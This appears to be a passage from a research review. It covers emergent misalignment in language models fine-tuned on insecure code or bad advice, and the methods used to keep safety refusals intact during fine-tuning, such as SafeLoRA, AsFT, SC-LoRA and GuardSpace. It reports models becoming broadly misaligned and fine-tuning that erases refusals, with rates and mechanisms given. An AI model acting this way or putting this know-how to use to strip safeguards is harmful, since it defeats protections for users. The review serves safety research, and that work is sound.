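Misalignment stayed low at every setting. The highest rate, 1.12%, was close to the instruction-tuned model's 1.00% after full fine-tuning on good medical advice. The researchers conclude that the structure of the update matters, not its norm.

The penalty also stopped the model from producing insecure code, so that conclusion is too strong. The experiment shows that a small full fine-tuning update causes little misalignment when the model has learned little of the task. Separating the effect of the update's norm from that of its structure would require comparing a small full fine-tuning update with a LoRA update of equal norm, where both models had learned the task equally well.

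A different test gives better support for the role of structure. The full fine-tuning update was reduced to its strongest components, and the shift was measured again. The cosine with the persona direction was about −0.12 with one component per matrix (rank one) and −0.08 with 32. So even at rank one, the full fine-tuning update moved the model away from the persona direction, while rank-one LoRA training moved the model toward it.

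### Full fine-tuning on bad advice

Full fine-tuning offers no general protection from emergent misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice instead of insecure code, about 22% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 13.9% with risky financial advice and 6.4% with reckless advice about extreme sports. The sports advice had the smallest effect even though it was the most openly harmful of the three according to independent ratings.

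The researchers suggest that bad advice is closer to general misbehavior than insecure code is, so a model can learn the broad trait directly even when it has ample capacity. This is hard to test because their geometric measure of closeness barely distinguished code from medical advice. They also didn't use LoRA to fine-tune on the medical data, so they can't tell from their results whether the choice of fine-tuning method matters for that data.

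The findings for insecure code may not extend to other models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, full fine-tuning on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o. In Gemma-2-27B, training on insecure code roughly doubled how often the model wrote insecure code, but misaligned answers rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, which was not quite statistically significant.

### Four smaller models with the opposite trend

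Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found that misalignment increased with LoRA rank. They trained four models on sycophantic answers, insecure code and bad medical advice, with one run for each combination:

| Model | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 27% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 37% | 36% |
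| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 10% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 19% | 25% |
| Average | 7% | 23% | 29% |

The two results don't necessarily conflict. These models are much smaller than Qwen2.5-32B, the training data included openly bad advice, and the published figures don't show insecure code separately. Nghiem and colleagues adapted only two kinds of attention matrix and trained on 1,000 examples at a time, so the rank-4 models may have learned less.

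Nghiem and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning on misleading professional advice and risky financial advice. In each of the 24 runs, 17% to 37% of answers were misaligned. When trained on the misleading advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 28% to 34% of the time, compared with 12% to 18% under LoRA at rank 16. Nghiem and colleagues take this as a sign that low rank had limited misalignment. They did not try full fine-tuning on insecure code, where Drake and Eberstadt found almost no misalignment.

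Nghiem and colleagues measured how fine-tuning shifted models along seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. LoRA and full fine-tuning shifted the models in nearly the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.98. This is weak evidence that the two methods have similar effects, because in Llama and Gemma, harmless training on math problems also shifted the models in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice.

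The size of the shift was more informative, but not sufficient on its own. Two Llama models moved equally far along the main direction, yet one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. A monitor that used only the overall size of the shift in the internal vectors missed 24% of the checkpoints with high misalignment, while one that used all seven trait scores missed 1.8%. These measurements are of internal vectors, not weights, but they suggest that size alone is a poor guide to emergent misalignment.

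### Adapters of rank one

Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that a LoRA adapter of rank one, the lowest possible rank, can cause emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by applying LoRA to a single layer.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, followed Turner's recipe and set $\alpha$ to 256 for their rank-one adapter, which multiplied the product $BA$ by 256. Their rank-32 adapters used an $\alpha$ of 64. The rank-one adapter's success therefore shows that a change in one direction is enough to make misbehavior spread, but it doesn't show that the change can be small.

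Turner's group also produced emergent misalignment by fully fine-tuning models of up to 14 billion parameters on bad advice instead of code. In 2026, Soligo and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in a 14-billion-parameter model. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Soligo's group also used openly harmful text, so neither study tests whether full fine-tuning prevents misalignment from insecure code in a larger model.

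Soligo's group argues that training finds general misalignment more easily than misbehavior confined to one subject, because the general solution reaches a lower loss with a smaller change and is more stable. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule, but no schedule gave clearly better behavior at a similar training loss. They used only LoRA, so a narrower solution might still be easier to reach with full fine-tuning.

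### Steering during training can backfire

Pushing a model away from a single direction thought to carry emergent misalignment can increase the misalignment rather than prevent it. Drake and Eberstadt did this while fully fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%, averaged over three runs. When they pushed in random directions instead, misalignment was 15.5% to 19.4%.

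They attribute this to the model compensating for the steering. Suppose the training data favor a shift of 1 unit along the persona direction, and the experimenter subtracts 2 units throughout training. The model must then learn a shift of 3 units to fit the data, and all 3 remain once the steering stops.

Blocking the persona direction worked better in another experiment. During LoRA training on insecure code, researchers removed this direction from the model's internal vectors in a group of late layers, then tested the model without the block. Of its coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% for a model trained with a random direction blocked. Both models had the same LoRA rank, so the difference supports the overlap hypothesis, though there was only one run of each.

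Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the direction helps with insecure code and can be harmful with bad advice. But they changed the intervention as well as the data. Subtracting a fixed amount pushes training toward a larger shift along the direction, because that shift cancels the subtraction. Complete removal doesn't have this effect, because no shift along the blocked direction can affect the loss through those layers. Testing both interventions on both kinds of data would show which change mattered.

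Removing the direction after training also reduced misalignment, from about 21% to 10% in the 32-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, while removing a random direction had no effect. About half of the misbehavior remained, so this direction can't account for all of it.

Domingues and colleagues found that changing the prompt was the most effective remedy for misalignment caused by training on insecure code. When they presented the code in the training examples as a legitimate security exercise, the misalignment rate with LoRA fell from 4.75% to zero. The proportion of insecure code the model wrote also fell, from 28% to 10%, so the remedy may work partly because the model learns less of the bad behavior. They also cite research in which some interventions only hid emergent misalignment, which reappeared when a prompt contained the right cue.

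### Is there one direction for misalignment?

The persona direction differs between datasets. After correcting for correlations that all of a model's internal vectors share, Drake and Eberstadt found a cosine similarity of 0.27 between the directions for insecure code and bad medical advice. For the other pairs of datasets, the similarity was between 0.03 and 0.12.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), training Olmo-3.1-32B on bad medical advice made 4.48% of its answers misaligned. Removing a misalignment direction extracted from that same model lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing one extracted from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. Overlap with a misalignment direction is therefore a meaningful predictor only if the direction comes from similar training data.

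Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, strongest on questions that resemble the training examples, rather than a general evil persona that the model acquires. Across their twelve combinations of model and dataset, answers became less harmful the further a question was from the training data, measured in the original model's internal vectors, with an average correlation of −0.73. When they instead told the models to act evil, they found no consistent pattern of this kind.

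Changing the format of the training examples, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice while keeping the content the same, lowered misalignment by an average of 52.5%. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that misbehavior spread more readily to prompts with the same task, such as tutoring or giving advice, than to prompts on the same topic. The difference between insecure code and bad advice under full fine-tuning could therefore be due as much to format as to how harmful the examples were.

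### How robust is the effect?

Some reported features of emergent misalignment come from quirks in the training data. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to resist the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

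Turner's group had reported that the direction of a rank-one adapter turns sharply as misalignment appears, a possible warning sign in the weights. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn in the first round of training but not in later ones, so it didn't reliably track behavior.

There is stronger evidence that narrow training can spread misbehavior at all. Nghiem and colleagues trained four models on the same questions about extreme sports, with either reckless or cautious answers. The reckless answers led to misalignment rates of 7% to 26%, and the cautious ones to at most 0.5%. Data that isn't deliberately bad can also cause some misalignment. Zhang and colleagues found that training on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions caused it, though less than training on the most downvoted ones.

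The choice of model can matter more than any of these details. Domingues and colleagues used the same LoRA settings on every model, and their overall measure of misbehavior rose by 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B but only 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. They suggest that the Qwen model's design limits what LoRA can change, because their adapters changed attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers. If so, a method that trained the remaining matrices might misalign the model.

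Askin and colleagues compared ordinary supervised training on a misaligned model's answers with distillation, in which a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each word. Distillation passed on more of the teacher's misalignment, even when the student trained only on text it had written itself. Both methods used LoRA adapters, so the difference came from the training signal, not the form of the update.

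Broad misbehavior may also need a stronger update than narrow misbehavior. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) mixed LoRA adapters trained on bad advice with an unrelated harmless adapter of equal norm. As the share of the harmless adapter grew, the broad misalignment faded before the bad advice. A model can therefore pass the usual eight-question test and still give harmful advice on the subject it was trained on.

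## Whether overlap with safety-related directions predicts the loss of safety

Researchers have tested the overlap hypothesis on refusal by measuring how much a fine-tuning update overlaps with safety-related directions, and by blocking changes along those directions to see whether the model stays safe. Measurement alone can mislead, because more aggressive training may increase both overlap and harm without one causing the other. Blocking gives stronger evidence if blocking other directions to the same extent preserves less safety.

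It also matters whether overlap is measured in weight space or activation space. Overlap in weight space compares a fine-tuning update with another change to the same weight matrices, such as the one made by safety training. Overlap in activation space compares the shift that the update causes in the model's internal vectors with a reference direction. The two measures can disagree because very different weight changes can shift the internal vectors in the same way.

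### How to build a safety subspace

Many open models come in a base version, which has only had pretraining, and an aligned version, which has also had instruction and safety training. Subtracting one from the other gives the alignment matrix for each layer:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

An experimenter takes the singular value decomposition of $V$ and uses the $k$ output directions with the largest singular values as the columns of $U_k$. These directions span the supposed safety subspace. Multiplying a later update on the left by $P=U_kU_k^\top$ keeps the part that writes to this subspace, and multiplying by $I-P$ keeps the rest.

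The alignment matrix contains everything the developer taught the model after pretraining, including how to hold a conversation, so its strongest directions may have little to do with safety.

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gave early support to the idea that safety depends on a small part of the weights. In Llama-2 chat models, the parts that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary instructions made up about 3% of the individual weights, or 2.5% of the ranks. With these parts removed, the models mostly stopped refusing but kept much of their general ability.

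Freezing the weights that mattered most for safety did little to preserve refusal. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 ordinary instructions, it failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests. With two thirds of its weights frozen, it still failed to refuse 89%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old safety mechanism. Freezing the layers that held edited facts also did little to protect those facts.

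### SafeLoRA step by step

SafeLoRA, the method introduced in *Safe LoRA*, corrects a LoRA update after training has finished:

1. Compute the alignment matrix $V$ for each layer.
2. Form the projection $\hat C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$.
3. Compute the cosine between the update $\Delta W$ and its projected version $\hat C\,\Delta W$.
4. If the cosine is below a chosen threshold, replace $\Delta W$ with $\hat C\,\Delta W$. Otherwise leave the update alone.

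The method assumes that an update far from the alignment directions is likely to damage safety. The small matrix from the earlier examples shows a problem with this. Let the developer's edit stand for safety training, so that $V$ has a 1 in row 1, column 2 and zeros elsewhere. Its only output direction is $(1,0)$, and projecting onto that direction gives

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad C\,\Delta_{\text{erase}}=\Delta_{\text{erase}},\qquad C\,\Delta_{\text{spare}}=0$$

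Undoing safety training means moving along $-V$. A projection onto the directions of $V$ allows movement both ways, so it keeps the update that erases the edit and removes the one that leaves the edit intact.

Another problem with the exact formula is that if $V$ is square and has full rank, $\hat C$ is the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing. The attention matrices trained in Llama-2-7B-Chat are square. But after training on 100 harmful examples, the model's harmfulness score was 4.66 out of 5 with plain LoRA and 1.18 with the exact projection. So either the alignment matrices lacked full rank or numerical errors in computing the inverse changed the result.

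For speed, the standard version of SafeLoRA uses a different matrix:

$$C=\frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

This step multiplies the part of the update along the $i$-th output direction of $V$ by $\sigma_i^2/\lVert V\rVert_F$, where $\sigma_i$ is the matching singular value, so it is not in general a projection. Averaged over all $d$ output directions, the factor is $\lVert V\rVert_F/d$. If $V$ had 4,096 outputs and a norm of 62, about that of the whole GPT-3 matrix that Hu and colleagues measured, the average factor would be 0.015. The step therefore nearly deletes an update unless the update lies mostly along the strongest alignment directions.

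On purely harmful data, projection seems to have erased the effects of fine-tuning. With every LoRA update projected, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 1.055 for harmfulness and 6.34 out of 10 for conversation quality, almost the same as before any fine-tuning (1.058 and 6.31). Results after full fine-tuning were similar (1.05 and 6.40). These experiments therefore can't separate the effect of removing dangerous directions from the effect of reducing the update's norm. A useful control would shrink each update by the same factor without changing its direction.

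Projecting only some of the updates is a better test, because the model still has to learn something. In a model trained on harmless dialogue summaries, projecting seven of the LoRA updates (about 11%) lowered harmfulness from 1.27 to 1.06 and slightly improved the summaries. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the projection barely changed harmfulness (from 1.16 to 1.15) and made the summaries slightly worse.

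Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA independently on four models and four harmless tasks. When they compared each method's most accurate checkpoint, SafeLoRA's was less harmful than plain LoRA's in 11 of the 16 cases and more harmful in the other five. For Qwen3-4B on math problems, SafeLoRA improved both safety and accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, it worsened both, raising harmful answers from 3.6% to 6.7% and lowering accuracy from 74% to 70%. Some of the largest apparent gains came from models whose incoherent answers the judge had scored as unsafe.

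### Protecting safety during training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, use the same alignment matrix but apply the constraint throughout training. Their method adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\lVert (I-C)\,\Delta W\rVert^2$$

Here $C$ projects onto the alignment direction, so the penalty discourages movement in any other direction. To justify this, Yang and colleagues measured how far they could move a model's weights before it became unsafe. Llama-2's weights could move 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along a direction learned from harmful data. The ratio was about 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2.

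They also found that the harmful direction was almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006. This is weak evidence that the two are specially related, because nearly any two directions are almost perpendicular in a space with billions of dimensions. If alignment is a single direction, almost every useful update is also almost perpendicular to it, so the AsFT penalty is nearly the same as a penalty on the norm of the whole update.

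The control experiment doesn't settle this. Penalizing movement along the alignment direction instead did not reduce harmfulness, but the norm hypothesis also predicts this result, because that direction would contain only a tiny part of the update. Penalizing all directions equally would be a better control.

Luo, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *SC-LoRA*, change only where LoRA starts. They run the original model on 256 examples of the new task and 256 harmful requests with refusals, recording the output $h$ of each weight matrix. They then compute

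$$M=(1-\beta)\,\mathbb E\big[h_{\text{new}}h_{\text{new}}^\top\big]-\beta\,\mathbb E\big[h_{\text{safe}}h_{\text{safe}}^\top\big]$$

and take the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These are output directions that the new task uses heavily and refusals use little, and a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on protecting refusals. The columns of $B$ start along these directions, but nothing keeps them there afterward.

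This experiment allows an unusually informative comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on math problems mixed with 1% harmful examples, and tried plain LoRA at three learning rates:

| Method | Learning rate | Math accuracy | Harmfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 41.5% | 2.25 |
| LoRA | 0.00002 | 31.7% | 1.12 |
| LoRA | 0.00005 | 37.7% | 2.28 |
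| LoRA | 0.0001 | 41.9% | 3.16 |
| SC-LoRA, $\beta=0.9$ | 0.00002 | 45.3% | 1.14 |

Before training, the model's harmfulness was 1.10. At the same learning rate, LoRA looked much safer than full fine-tuning, but when the two methods had about the same math accuracy, LoRA was less safe. Each result comes from a single run, and the learning rate for full fine-tuning was not tuned.

SC-LoRA learned more than either method and lost almost no safety. Its low learning rate may have helped but can't fully explain this, because another LoRA variant with the same rank and learning rate reached 43.8% on math but had a harmfulness score of 4.24. That variant starts from the directions most important to the new task, without regard to refusals. This comparison is some of the best evidence that the choice of directions matters, although the two updates may still have differed in norm.

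Luo and colleagues also used SC-LoRA to protect factual knowledge. Before math training, Llama-2-7B averaged 25.8% on three sets of factual questions. Afterward it averaged 18.3% with plain LoRA and 22.7% with SC-LoRA, which also did better on math. Even with SC-LoRA, accuracy on one of the three sets fell from 18.9% to 10.6%.

### Blocking changes to harmful prompts

GuardSpace, from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, works on the inputs to each matrix instead of its outputs. The experimenters run the original model on harmful prompts and record the input vectors. They then build a projector $P$ onto the directions that these vectors don't use, and insert it into the adapter:

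$$W'x+BAPx$$

$Px$ is zero for any recorded harmful input, so the adapter adds nothing to the output, whatever values $A$ and $B$ take during training. This makes $\mathbb E[(v_j\cdot x)^2]$ zero for every direction the update uses in the earlier formula for the damage done by an update.

Suppose the harmful input to the small matrix is $e_2$. Then $P$ keeps only the first input direction, so $\Delta_{\text{erase}}P=0$ and $\Delta_{\text{spare}}P=\Delta_{\text{spare}}$. GuardSpace blocks the update that erases the edit and allows the harmless one, which is the reverse of what SafeLoRA's projection does.

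If every trained matrix has such a projector, the recorded prompts also reach later layers unchanged. Freezing a few layers doesn't achieve this. The protection is only approximate for harmful prompts that the experimenters didn't record.

An exact version is also impossible with enough data, because once harmful prompts supply 4,096 independent input vectors to a matrix with 4,096 inputs, no input direction is left unused. A practical method then has to allow updates in directions that the prompts use only slightly, as the method in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) does.

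GuardSpace also starts the adapter from the pieces of the matrix that matter least on harmful prompts, and freezes the rest. After training on math problems, the model gave harmful answers to 3.6% of harmful requests, compared with 14.4% for AsFT, and its math accuracy was slightly higher (28.0% against 26.0%).

The next table shows average results for Llama-2-7B-Chat across film reviews, news topics and math problems. The GuardSpace row comes from Zhang and colleagues and the others from Yang and colleagues, who mixed 10% harmful examples into each dataset. Both groups report the same averages for AsFT.

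| Method | Harmful answers | Accuracy on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 40.5% | 67.5% |
| SafeLoRA | 17.6% | 64.7% |
| AsFT | 8.1% | 67.9% |
| GuardSpace | 2.4% | 69.8% |

AsFT and GuardSpace reduced harm without lowering average accuracy, so they did not preserve safety merely by learning less. On news topics, AsFT and plain LoRA both had 84.3% accuracy, but 4.0% of AsFT's answers were harmful, compared with 17.6% of LoRA's.

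These tests provide less evidence about forgetting during harmless fine-tuning. When Yang and colleagues left the harmful examples out of the news task, plain LoRA produced only 2.4% harmful answers, and AsFT 1.6%. In a similar test on harmless dialogue summaries, harmfulness was 1.18 with plain LoRA and 1.10 with SC-LoRA. Most of the benefit in the larger tests may therefore come from preventing the model from learning to comply, rather than from preserving a refusal habit it would otherwise have forgotten.

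### Do alignment directions belong to safety?

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether the directions in the alignment matrix are specific to safety, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They also built a second kind of safety subspace by training the base models only on safe answers, which reduces the influence of general instruction training.

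First they fine-tuned models on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful answers and projected each update onto subspaces of increasing size. As controls, they used randomly chosen singular vectors of the alignment matrix and the top singular vectors of a random matrix.

The share of the update's squared norm inside the subspace grew in proportion to the subspace's size. It was about the same for math and harmful updates, and for real and random subspaces. Overlap with the alignment directions, measured this way, can't predict which update will damage safety.

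The strongest alignment directions affected behavior more than random ones, for both useful and harmful updates. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions make any training more effective. But the difference was sometimes small or absent. With three quarters of the directions retained after harmful training, Llama-3.2-1B had a harmfulness score of 3.66 for the strongest directions and about 3.55 for the two controls. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 1.90 for the strongest directions and 1.92 and 1.83 for the controls.

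They then trained models on a mixture of 80% math problems and 20% harmful examples. The table shows math accuracy and harmfulness when they retained only the part of the update in half of the directions:

| Model | Before training | Whole update | Strongest alignment directions | Random choice of alignment directions | Directions of a random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47%, 1.55 | 60%, 2.16 | 55%, 1.80 | 53%, 1.63 | 52%, 1.68 |
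| Qwen2.5-3B | 61%, 1.47 | 73%, 1.99 | 65%, 1.69 | 64%, 1.62 | 64%, 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74%, 1.30 | 81%, 1.96 | 75%, 1.60 | 76%, 1.46 | 75%, 1.48 |

Accuracy and harmfulness rose together, which supports the claim that safety and general learning are entangled. But in the 7-billion-parameter model, the strongest alignment directions added 0.30 to harmfulness, compared with 0.16 and 0.18 for the controls, with no extra gain in math accuracy. The differences are small, but they suggest that these directions may be somewhat more closely connected to safety than the paper concludes.

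In the reverse test, Ponkshe and colleagues removed the strongest alignment directions from the mixed update after training. This had no special benefit for safety, because harmfulness fell at about the same rate as when they removed random directions. Math accuracy fell faster than with random directions.

### Comparing the updates with one another

There could still be a safety subspace somewhere else in the weights. If so, safety training and harmful training should both change it, in opposite ways, while math training should barely change it. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for this pattern by comparing the strongest directions of the weight updates from the three kinds of training, using the same overlap measure as Hu and colleagues.

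Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. In the aligned models, the math and harmful updates overlapped the most, more than the harmful and alignment updates did. In the models trained only on safe answers, the math update overlapped more with the safety update than the harmful update did. The results were similar in individual layers and after a different kind of safety training.

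The first result has a possible explanation that doesn't involve safety. The math and harmful updates could be more alike because both started from the same aligned model, whereas the alignment update started from the base model and came from the developer's own training. The result for models trained on safe answers is harder to explain this way, because the safe and harmful answers came from the same collection but their updates still overlapped less.

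Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations from 5,000 math prompts with those from two sets of harmful prompts. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the math prompts. But this measure could easily miss a single important direction. Two 100-dimensional subspaces that share 99 directions have an overlap of 0.99, even if the remaining direction determines whether the model refuses.

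*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) examines whether different safety datasets lead to the same safety region. It also concludes that safety is unlikely to reside in separable subspaces.

### How defenders of subspace methods can respond

A protective method can work without a subspace that contains only safety, as long as there are enough directions in which the model can learn the new task without changing its answers to harmful prompts. GuardSpace looks for these directions in the inputs to each matrix, whereas the weight-space tests by Ponkshe and colleagues covered directions in weight updates. The overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues found between math and harmful prompts implies that blocking the inputs used by harmful prompts will also restrict some useful learning. In the GuardSpace experiments, this restriction was too small to lower accuracy below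 that of plain LoRA.

Their results are a more serious problem for SafeLoRA and AsFT, which rely on the alignment matrix. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) respond by weakening the parts of an update outside the alignment subspace instead of deleting them. They report that this greatly reduces successful attacks while preserving most of what the model had learned. The method could work even if safety and useful learning share directions, but it could also work by reducing the update's norm.

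Another response is that experimenters are looking for the safety subspace in the wrong coordinates. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites internal vectors as combinations of more specific features. Under its assumptions, it proves that searching the original vectors can't get arbitrarily close to the true safety subspace, while searching the features can. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) also changes coordinates, to separate safety from task learning in the weights. If either approach is right, failing to find a safety subspace in the original coordinates doesn't show that none exists.

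*Safety at One Shot* (2026) offers more direct evidence of a compact structure. It finds that the gradients that would restore safety lie mostly in a few directions, and that the gradients from a single refusal example nearly span them. However, this doesn't show that the directions are specific to safety, because a math problem might produce gradients in them too.

### A direction that points back toward earlier training

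In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (June 2026), Samuele Poppi and Lukas propose that fine-tuning pulls a model back toward an earlier stage of its training. They argue that long early training establishes the model's dominant behavior, and that later safety training moves the model only a short distance away. Further training, even on harmless data, can then undo part of that movement.

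One study defined a reversion direction from the model's training history and measured how closely the drift in the model's internal vectors followed that direction. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.43 after one update and 0.65 by step 20. All 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions.

The comparison with random directions is weaker than it sounds, because internal vectors usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Real changes can therefore line up far more than random directions do. In some models, the shifts from harmless math training and bad medical advice lined up in this way.

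Poppi and Lukas also blocked movement along the reversion direction. After 100 steps, the cosine was −0.21 instead of 0.65, and harmfulness was 8.5% instead of 19.0%, with little loss on the new task. This is much better evidence that the direction contributes to the damage. They do not claim that it is the only safety direction, and the remaining 8.5% may have other causes.

The finding is about activation space. It doesn't show that the weight update overlaps with the alignment matrix, or that a lower-rank method would avoid the reversion direction.

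### Do these findings conflict?

A direction can affect safety without being specific to it. Suppose one direction in a model's internal vectors affects both whether the model refuses and how formally it answers. Fine-tuning that shifts the vectors along this direction could weaken refusal. Blocking the shift would prevent this, and would also preserve the model's formality, because the direction isn't a separate safety subspace.

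Entanglement mainly limits what the model can learn under the block. The block would make it harder to learn a new task that requires less formal answers, but wouldn't affect tasks that don't need the direction. Poppi and Lukas found little loss of performance on their task. This is compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding of shared directions.

The timing of the intervention may also explain some of the difference. Ponkshe and colleagues removed directions from finished updates, which also removed whatever the model had learned through them. Blocking a direction during training lets the model learn the task another way. Subtracting a fixed amount along a direction made one model compensate and become more misaligned, a problem that blocking avoids.

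Research on steering vectors, which change a model's behavior by adding a fixed vector to its activations, has found a similar pattern. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) isolated the part of each steering vector that weakened refusal. These harmful parts had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84 across different behaviors, so they overlapped but did not point in the same direction. Removing the average of three of them from a fourth steering vector restored only some of the lost safety, and removing each vector's own harmful part worked better. Blocking a fixed direction may therefore prevent some of the damage from fine-tuning, but the best direction to block probably depends on what the model is learning.
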